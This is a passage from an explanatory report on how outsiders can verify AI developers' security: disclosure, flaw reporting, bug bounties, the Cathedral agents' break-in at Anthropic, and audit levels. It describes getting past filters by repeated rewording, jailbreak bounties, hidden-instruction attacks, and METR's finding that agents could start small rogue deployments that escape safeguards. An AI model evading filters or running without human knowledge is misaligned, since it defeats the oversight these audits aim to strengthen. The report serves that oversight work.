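Describing a company's defences can also help attackers, as developers themselves argue. When asked for the index how it organised its staff, Anthropic replied that publishing this could put employees who work on sensitive parts of the model at risk. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs did publish their organisation charts. For several other questions, Anthropic cited competitive advantage, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Both reasons can be sincere, but it is hard for outsiders to tell when a company cites security to protect a competitive advantage.

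Cryptographers have a traditional answer to the objection. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Designs leak because many people have to know them, and they are hard to replace. A key is short, few people need it, and its owner can change it in minutes. Openness also lets independent experts look for mistakes. Modern encryption follows Kerckhoffs's principle. A typical key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so an attacker who knew the design and tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

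Much of an AI company's security works the same way. The company can reveal that it encrypts its weights, requires two people to approve access and limits how fast data can leave the building. If these measures are sound, disclosing them should not help a thief much. A company that fears publishing even this much may be relying on secrecy to hide weak defences.

Kerckhoffs's principle is less helpful for defences that have no key. Suppose a filter blocks harmful requests, but one rewording in 10,000 gets past it, and the developer closes any account after 100 blocked attempts. An attacker who can test the filter only through the developer's service has about a 1% chance of success per account. Someone with a private copy of the filter could try 100,000 rewordings unnoticed and would almost certainly find one that worked. The developer would then have to retrain the filter, which takes longer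 than changing a key. Secrecy therefore adds some protection, but a developer should not count on it lasting.

The weights are another awkward case because the developer has to keep them secret, like a key, but they fill terabytes, many computers need copies, and the developer cannot make stolen ones useless by issuing new ones. The principle also concerns a system's design, not its current faults, and few people would want the hospital's supplier to announce which of its servers still needed repairs.

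These limits are a reason for graded disclosure, in which some recipients get more detail than others. The public could learn which attackers the defences are meant to stop, which systems they cover, and when outsiders last tested them. A hospital that signed a confidentiality agreement could also see a summary of the test results and a list of the companies that handle its records. Only a regulator or auditor would see weaknesses that the developer had not yet fixed, and nobody outside the developer would receive passwords or keys.

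There is some evidence that some public disclosure is practical. Wan and colleagues think that publishing the information they ask for about theft prevention would weaken security little, if at all. They point out that Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both disclosed enough to earn the point for theft prevention. Anthropic has also argued for public visibility into developers' safety practices in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*.

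Graded disclosure has drawbacks. Every additional recipient might leak the information, and a regulator that held a list of several developers' unfixed weaknesses would be an attractive target for attackers. The hospital would also get less detail than the regulator, even though its patients' records are at stake. An official might know that a supplier's security was poor but be legally forbidden to tell the hospital.

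### When true and false statements look alike

A careless supplier can copy a careful one's promises word for word. The more often careless suppliers would publish a sentence such as "Only authorised staff can copy our model's weights", the less the hospital should learn from it.

Suppose half of all suppliers are careful and all of the careful ones publish the sentence. If 90% of the careless ones publish it too, the chance that a supplier who publishes it is careful is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9), or about 53%, barely more than the 50% the hospital would assume without it. If the risk of exposure reduced the share of careless suppliers who publish it to 30%, the chance would rise to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3), or about 77%. The same sentence would be better evidence because fewer careless suppliers would risk lying.

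Penalties for false statements can have this effect only if somebody is likely to detect them. A supplier that saves $5 million a year by neglecting security, and faces a 10% chance of a $1 million fine for lying about it, expects to pay only $100,000. More detailed disclosures help a little, since a detailed lie is harder to keep consistent and gives employees more to contradict. But a reader without access to the company's systems can't check the document against them.

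Honest mistakes are even harder to deter. During the eleven months when Anthropic overlooked the gap in its filters, its staff could have written in good faith that the filters had no gaps. A customer comparing that statement with a competitor's accurate one would have had no reason to prefer either.

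## Flaw reports from outside researchers

A supplier can state in good faith that its filters have no gaps and still be wrong. Customers can't detect the error from the statement, but someone who attacks the filters and gets past them can. Independent researchers have tested ordinary software this way for decades, and they and the software companies have settled on a routine for reporting flaws.

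### The routine for ordinary software

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can read other patients' bookings on the hospital's appointments website, and that hundreds of hospitals have bought the same program. Announcing the flaw at once would tell every thief where to look, but keeping quiet would leave it open for the next person to find. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between the two:

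1. The researcher confirms the flaw and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to the company that makes the program. If nobody replies, an outside coordinator can try to reach the company.
3. A deadline starts to run. Once it passes, the researcher may publish the flaw even if the company has not fixed it.
4. The company writes a fix, and the hospitals install it.
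5. The flaw gets a public identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999. A hospital can then check whether its own programs contain the flaw.
6. The researcher publishes the technical details after the hospitals have had time to install the fix.

Anthropic follows this routine when its models find flaws in other people's software, and it is about to shorten the waiting times. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets out the changes:

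| Anthropic's waiting times | For reports made in 2026 | For reports made from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before it turns to an outside coordinator, if nobody replies | 30 days | 15 days |
| Before it publishes a serious flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Before it publishes any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Between a fix and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Before it publishes a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

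The old deadlines were based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw within a few months. AI has made that much more likely. In an invented example, if attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a flaw that a researcher has reported, the risk over three months is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. If the monthly chance is 20%, the three-month risk is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a one-month deadline cuts it to 20%. The shorter deadline helps only if the company can write a fix within the month. Anthropic will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and it accepts that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on software maintainers.

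Deadlines also slip. In November, Anthropic had still not published some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the affected projects another 30 days.

The same month, the security company Alt Security described dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that connects AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that all five flaws the researchers had made public had fixes, while many they had reported privately did not. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so this doesn't prove that publicity speeds up repairs. The hospital's agent might use such software to book appointments, but the hospital's managers couldn't find out whether that software was still waiting for a fix.

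### Why flaws in models fit the routine badly

Those were flaws in program code, which engineers can rewrite. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues), a paper on reporting AI security problems, argues that applying the existing routine to AI itself is "doomed to fail". If a researcher finds that a certain kind of referral letter makes the hospital's system leave out an allergy, nearly every step of the routine becomes harder.

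The developer may not be able to reproduce the flaw, because a model can respond differently to the same letter each time. If the letter works once in 50 attempts on average and the developer tries it 20 times, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that the developer will not see the failure. A 95% chance of seeing it would require 149 attempts. An attacker who sent 50 such letters would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reports that when Anthropic expanded its rewards for model flaws that year, it did not accept failures that appeared only once and could not be repeated. That rule excludes flukes, but it may also exclude rare failures that a patient attacker could exploit.

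The flaw may also have no complete fix. The developer can train the model to resist the letter or add a filter, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that there are often dozens or hundreds of ways to construct a harmful input, and a defence against one may not stop the others. The deadline then loses much of its purpose. Publishing a flaw that nobody can fix helps attackers, but the hospital stays unaware of the risk if the flaw is never published.

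It is also unclear who should receive the report. Models from several developers may share the weakness, so Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to write separately to each company affected. If one company announces the problem early, it exposes the others' customers. Other businesses may have adapted the same model for their own products, as some have done with Meta's Llama models for medical uses, and the researcher may not know who they are. The cause can also be hard to establish, since it could be bad training data, weights taken from another model or faulty code. Each company therefore has a reason to think the problem is somebody else's.

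Finally, the developer may deny that the behaviour is a flaw. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of confusing red with green, which matters far more in a self-driving car than in a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. Developers also have to decide which risks their users have accepted. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting that lets it change files without asking each time, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic considers this the responsibility of the user who chose the setting and does not count it as a vulnerability.

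Calling flaw reporting for AI "doomed to fail" still seems too strong. Makers of spam filters have never had a complete fix for spam, but they benefit from reports of what gets through. Many reports about AI products also concern the software around the model, where the usual routine of reporting a flaw and fixing it works. For example, within a day a supplier can withdraw an agent's permission to send email, even if nobody ever works out how to make the model ignore hidden instructions.

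### Sharing reports between developers

Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches called disclosure datasets. Developers would have time to prepare before each release and could all use the same examples to strengthen their next models. Because nearly all models are already known to have weaknesses, the researchers recommend focusing on which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

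Developers may refuse to share the model or the data involved in an attack, which makes it hard for anyone else to confirm a report. A researcher may be able to get around this by reproducing the problem on a public model, but only if they have correctly identified its cause. For example, if a certain string of text makes a secret model repeat private training data, the researcher could show the same effect on a public model, and other developers could then test their own.

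In 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and many co-authors proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports and a shared way to send each report to every developer it might concern. Researchers would then not have to guess whom to contact.

Public databases don't yet give a full picture of AI security flaws. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws as they stood in June 2025. The largest, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had more than 4,500 entries, but it drew them from published papers and news reports and covered harms of every kind. Only one collection, AIRD, was devoted to AI security. Most did not accept reports directly from the people who found the problems. The hospital would therefore learn very little from finding no entry for its supplier's model.

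### Safe harbour and bug bounties

The terms of service for popular AI models often prohibit attempts to get past their safeguards, so researchers who look for flaws in good faith could be sued or lose their accounts. Longpre said in Duo's *The Emerging Ecosystem Dedicated to AI Accountability* that some teams avoided sensitive subjects or hesitated to release results, while elite teams with connections at the large developers felt safer. The published evidence may therefore come disproportionately from people the developers already know.

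In March 2024, Longpre and about 350 others signed an open letter asking AI developers to protect people who do research in good faith and follow the rules for reporting it. The letter asked for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to close their accounts for the research. Researchers need both, because someone who has lost their account can't continue testing even if nobody sues them.

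Anthropic offers legal protection. It promises not to take action against researchers who, in its "sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, but the promise does not mention accounts. Its general bug bounty pays for reports of flaws in its code and infrastructure. The bounty excludes jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), but researchers can report them by email.

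A separate programme pays up to $35,000 for a jailbreak that works across a wide range of dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic selects the participants and gives them free access to a model for testing, which meets some of the requests in the letter. In return, they sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids them to reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has fixed the problem. The programme may make the model safer, but customers get hardly any evidence of this.

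Under the general bounty, researchers may publish, but Anthropic asks them to wait for its written confirmation before they tell anyone else that a flaw exists. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each report within three working days. Its rules refer to the guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the bounty, but otherwise set no date after which a researcher may publish without the written confirmation. From January, Anthropic will normally give other companies 30 days to fix a serious flaw.

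OpenAI and Google run bounties too, but at least four of the companies in the 2025 transparency index published no safe harbour policy.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 a dispute over these rules became public. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to attack Anthropic under the bug bounty. It got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic and other companies buy from a supplier. The *Washington Post* obtained a draft of Cathedral's report. Yildirim (2026) summarises the two accounts in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) adds details in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*.

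| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How long it took | Under 12 hours | Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and internal messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic user account records |
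| Whether Cathedral kept to the rules | It kept its access to data to an absolute minimum | It did not fully follow the rules or disclose everything it had done |
| How much it matters | It should be a "wake-up call" for every American company | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security |

Anthropic says that the agents did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. Outsiders can't check this, but Cathedral had strong reasons to announce any bigger success, so the fact that it didn't claim one is some evidence that Anthropic is right.

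The two accounts of the timing are compatible because Cathedral's 12 hours exclude the days it spent on a route that failed. Those days are modest evidence that Anthropic's own software is well defended. They are weaker evidence that the company as a whole is secure, because a real attacker would also have moved on to an easier target.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement from an Anthropic spokesperson that the company's monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic ended the access the same day and found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. It also switched off the affected software until the supplier confirmed a fix. The response was quick, but the word "some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest of the activity.

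Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, though all companies find this difficult.

The argument over the rules is partly about how much a researcher may do to demonstrate a flaw. Anthropic's rules, as of May 2026, let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove that it exists. Researchers must not deliberately open any data, and they must report any they see and keep none of it. A researcher who opened one salary record to show that the flaw was serious could honestly call that the minimum and still have broken the rules. Without a full log of what the agents did, outsiders can't tell whether Cathedral went further than that.

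It's also unclear how well the bounty suits flaws in suppliers' software. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy excluded systems run by outside companies. Under the May 2026 rules, Anthropic can choose to pay $100 for a flaw that another company fixes with Anthropic's coordination. Few skilled people would spend days looking for such flaws for $100, so those who do probably have another motive.

### What the public learned, and what it cost

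Anthropic's published policies concentrate on protecting model weights. Before October, customers could not have learned from them that flaws in ordinary business software could expose staff discussions of advanced models, or that outsiders could find a way in within a day. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had publicly criticised its reliance on such software, but Cathedral showed that the danger was real. It also prompted Anthropic to reveal how its monitoring had performed, which is evidence customers seldom get.

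Outsiders had exposed lapses at AI companies before. Fortune (2026) first reported the existence of Anthropic's Mythos model, after the company left details of it in a publicly accessible database. In September, ethical hackers found flaws that exposed several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to Yildirim. Such cases show that particular defences failed, but they are a poor way to compare companies, since a developer may avoid public reports of its flaws by threatening researchers with lawsuits. The hospital would learn more by asking each supplier how many flaw reports it received last year and how long it took to fix the serious ones.

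The public still doesn't know whose software Cathedral exploited. Cathedral told the supplier about the flaws but withheld the supplier's name for security reasons. That protected customers while the flaws were unfixed, but it also means the hospital can't find out whether it uses the same product, or ask whether anyone got into its systems before the fix.

Both companies had a commercial interest in how people saw the case. Cathedral sells security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, so a dramatic result was good advertising. Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month, so it would have preferred the breach to sound minor.

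Tests like this also take defenders' time, because a security team can't safely assume that an intruder is friendly. AI adds to this work by letting anyone produce plausible reports in bulk. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every report and may close reports that are only theoretical. But demonstrations on live systems can expose the data of people who never agreed to take part. In the Cathedral case, these people included employees whose pay was in the records and customers whose contact details were in the sales system. They have only Cathedral's word that it looked at as little as possible.

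## Audits by independent parties

Cathedral learned about Anthropic's security by breaking in, so it could report only on the systems it reached, and the public had to weigh the accounts of two parties that each had a stake in the matter. An auditor works by agreement with the company and can read its records, question its staff and compare what it promises with what it does. Airline passengers already benefit from such checks. The hospital could too, if auditors saw enough of a developer's work and had good reason to report what they found.

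### How an audit differs from a test, a certificate and a state inspection

In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically checks whether an organisation's claims are true and its practices meet the relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean audits of the companies that develop the most capable models, in which the auditors have deep and secure access to information that isn't public.

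An evaluation measures something specific about a model or an organisation, such as how often an agent obeys hidden instructions. An audit is broader and may include dozens of evaluations. A certificate records somebody's finding that an organisation met a standard at a certain time. A hospital may see its supplier's ISO 27001 certificate without seeing the audit behind it. A state inspector can have legal powers to enter premises, demand documents and impose penalties, whereas a private auditor works under a contract and can usually look only where the contract allows.

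Brundage and colleagues argue against relying mainly on governments to do the auditing, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and because government auditing would concentrate power over AI in one institution. They would rather have private auditors do the work while governments set the rules, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They also use an example from aviation to show the danger of the state delegating too much. Before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, regulators had let the manufacturer certify much of its own work, and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

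### What auditors would examine

The proposal covers four categories of risk:

1. Intentional misuse, such as criminals using a model to attack computers.
2. Unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files.
3. Information security, including theft of weights or customers' data and sabotage of models.
4. Harm that emerges from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

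Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that did not cause very significant harm and those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with self-driving cars. The third category matters most to the hospital, but it covers failures of confidentiality and integrity and leaves out availability. An auditor who kept to the list might never ask what would happen to the discharge letters if the developer's computers went down.

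Auditors would examine the company as a whole, because they can be right about one system and still wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one, perhaps an internal version with wider permissions.
- The developer relaxes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings describe a system that no longer exists.
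- Each part is safe alone but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The public service is well defended but the store of weights is not.

Auditors therefore need to examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and under what pressures. The proposal excludes companies that only build on somebody else's model, so auditors would not examine them. If the hospital's supplier rents its model from a developer, even an excellent audit of the developer could miss the supplier's shared password.

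### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors checked and how much they took on trust. An AAL describes only confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's defences are very poor. RAND's security levels, by contrast, describe the attackers that a company's defences should stop.

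| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access to models | Outputs of several versions, with some filters on or off | Some internal data, samples of training logs, all safeguards removable | Weights of every model, training data, detailed computing records | The same, plus logs that reveal any tampering |
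| Access to the company | Written statements, a few documents, key staff | Records of decisions and past incidents, staff from several departments | Any system, decision or relevant person | Full access for several separate teams, inspections at short notice |
| What auditors take on trust | Most of what the company tells them | That their samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |
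| Deception they could detect | None that is deliberate and careful | Selective reporting of good test results, but not sophisticated fraud | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Even fairly small secret training runs |
| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and three of its staff are among the proposal's many co-authors. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low but not negligible, and it gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of its argument. Reviewing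 a company's own case is quick, but the reviewer starts from the evidence the company chose to include.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, but they gather it from samples. If a developer runs 40 AI systems and four have a serious weakness, an auditor who examines ten at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. If only one system is weak, the chance of missing it is 75%. Both figures hold only if the list of 40 is complete, because no sample can include a system that the developer left off the list.

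AAL-3 auditors could examine anything they wanted for years. But Brundage and colleagues accept that, when the stakes were very high, someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on the auditors' findings. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy such a sceptic. Its standard comes from arms control, where rival governments need proof that does not depend on goodwill. It could be used, for example, to check a safety agreement between the United States and China.

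The hospital needs much less than that, because it is mainly worried about carelessness rather than an elaborate plot. AAL-2 auditors should catch careless security in whichever parts of a developer they sample. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but $1 million would be only about 1.3% of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Both levels also require solving some hard technical problems.

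One problem is completeness. AAL-3 and AAL-4 auditors have to know that nobody has left out anything important, but an employee can switch off a safeguard in a moment or carry weights out of a building on a USB stick. Computing records help because training a large model takes a great deal of computing, which is hard to hide, but the records have to be nearly complete. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips and can account for 97% of their time over a year. The missing 3% is about 26 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the missing time allows about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, well above the 10²⁵ at which the EU code's security rules usually start to apply.

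Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. The company can vet the auditors and divide its secrets among them, so that no auditor sees all of them. It can also use cryptography to prove some facts about data without revealing it, but these methods are still too slow for the largest models.

Findings also go out of date. A developer may change its filters or instructions several times a week, and each change could invalidate an earlier finding. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when something they depend on changes. That requires constant automatic monitoring and agreement about which changes matter. There is no such agreement yet.

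Simpler measures could help in the meantime. Companies or governments could pay rewards to employees who reveal what auditors were not shown. If a company refuses access without justification, auditors could also count that against it, as financial auditors already do.

### What auditors need to see

| Kind of access | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs (black-box) | How a model responds to the inputs the auditor tries | How it responds to a rare trigger, or what other models the company has |
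| Weights and internal activity (white-box) | Whether there are internal signs of hidden behaviour, and how further training changes the model | What the activity means, where no tool can interpret it |
| Documents | What the company decided, and whether that matched its policy | Anything that nobody wrote down |
| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | Anything that staff do not know or will not discuss |
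| Computing records | Whether the company could have trained a model in secret | Whether a recorded training run was what the company says it was |

Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025, which Brundage and colleagues think is too little for several reasons. A developer may use its riskiest models only internally, where no customer can test them. An auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards to find out how much harm could result if they failed. An auditor who sees only outputs also can't easily confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

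Games in which investigators searched models for hidden behaviour gave only mixed support for white-box access. For security audits, access to documents, staff and computing records probably matters more at present than access to weights, since auditors can't find out how many employees are able to copy a model by questioning the model.

More access is useful only if auditors have time to use it. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A team of six spending two minutes on each document would need about three years to read a million. An AI model could read them much faster, but then the audit would depend on the model, which might be one of the audited company's own.

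Auditors need confidentiality too, because a developer that sees their test questions can train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on the questions without permission.

Deep access also makes the auditor a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole a key to public AI models in March and ran up a large bill with it. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to get internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group reached anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. An auditor that held several developers' secrets would need defences about as good as theirs.

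### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the nearest thing so far to an audit of the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI capabilities were improving.

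METR assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It examined what harm the agents were capable of, whether they might attempt it, and whether they could get past the safeguards. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

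The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company decided which of its private information METR could publish, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the release of its information. A company with something embarrassing in its information would have had the most reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether a fifth developer started and then withdrew.

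METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected what it published. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions, which it stands by. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, though a hospital choosing between two developers would want those comparisons.

The pilot falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It covered only four weeks and relied heavily on what the companies chose to share, which is typical of AAL-1, but it also included each company's internal use of AI, which goes beyond the usual AAL-1 focus on one system. It examined one kind of unintended behaviour, so the hospital would have learned very little about the safety of its patients' records even from a perfect result.

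### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

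Six METR staff had moved into Anthropic by mid-October, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two more evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

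An evaluator who is present every day has advantages over one who visits for a month. They can watch decisions being made instead of reading a tidy account later, and they are more likely to hear about systems missing from the official list.

Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a badge and a desk, and go to staff drinks on Fridays, will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo's two demands are hard to reconcile, since auditors who need access to people will inevitably get to know them. Replacing the evaluators every year or two would limit the friendships, but each new team would have to learn how the company works from scratch.

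METR had close ties to the industry before it embedded evaluators at Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. This last point seriously weakens Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law and the bank can't remove the supervisor over a critical report. Amodei has since included embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which could remove this weakness if Congress passed it.

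The other dispute is about redaction. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic can remove information that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thought a company that reserved the right to redact in its first proposal had "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards predicted that redaction decisions would be political and commercial rather than technical.

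The first big test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is at least partly commercial, as Edwards had predicted, although Anthropic could reply that helping its rivals go faster would itself be dangerous. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

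METR published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have wanted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up of its research from AI, but put it at less than double. In the private version, its best estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative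 than "less than two". The public statement was probably true, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two. Nobody outside the company could have pointed this out without seeing the private version.

So far, redaction has affected the evidence more than the conclusion. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR is more independent, which depends partly on who pays it.

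### When the audited company pays

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluators, but has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has little to gain from a report that frightens those businesses.

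Payment can affect an audit even when the auditor is honest. Suppose an auditor finds a serious weakness and has a 40% chance of losing a client worth $1 million a year for five years by reporting it. The expected cost of reporting is $2 million. If the auditor plays the weakness down, there might be a 5% chance that a breach exposes the failure and costs the auditor $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, so the expected cost is $1 million. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to keep quiet, and may come to believe that the weakness was not so serious.

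Financial auditing has long had this problem. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, which had also been selling it consulting services, had approved its accounts. Brundage and colleagues use the case to illustrate what can happen when auditors depend heavily on a few large clients. Congress responded to the collapse with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set standards for auditors, inspect their work and punish bad practice.

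In the invented example, an oversight board that repeated one audit in ten and could impose a $20 million penalty for a missed weakness would raise the auditor's expected cost of keeping quiet from $1 million to nearly $3 million, making it cheaper to report the weakness. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company would instead remove the financial reason to keep quiet, because the auditor would no longer risk losing the client and the $2 million.

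Brundage and colleagues want both kinds of remedy. Their version of the PCAOB for AI would accredit auditors and could revoke their credentials. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries, and several governments could share in appointing them. They also recommend that:

- payment never depends on the result;
- lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit;
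- auditors disclose their other financial ties, and wait for a time before they move to or from a company they audit;
- audit firms keep auditing separate from consulting, and avoid depending on any one client.

Other industries usually limit an auditing firm's income from one client to 10% or 15% of its annual fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI, where there are only a few clients. For AAL-3 audits, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new ways of paying by the end of 2026, but under Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, the audited company still pays.

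According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed requiring each large developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company. The proposal also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. A fee is a financial tie, so the first rule must either make an exception for fees or require someone else to pay them. The assignment system seems more valuable because it would remove the evaluator's main reason to please the company.

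Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even after the American reforms, financial auditors still have conflicts of interest and sometimes follow procedures while missing the larger problem. The public also tends to think that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, when auditors promise much less. The hospital's managers could easily make the same mistake about a developer that advertises an AAL-1 audit.

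### A shortage of auditors and of things to check

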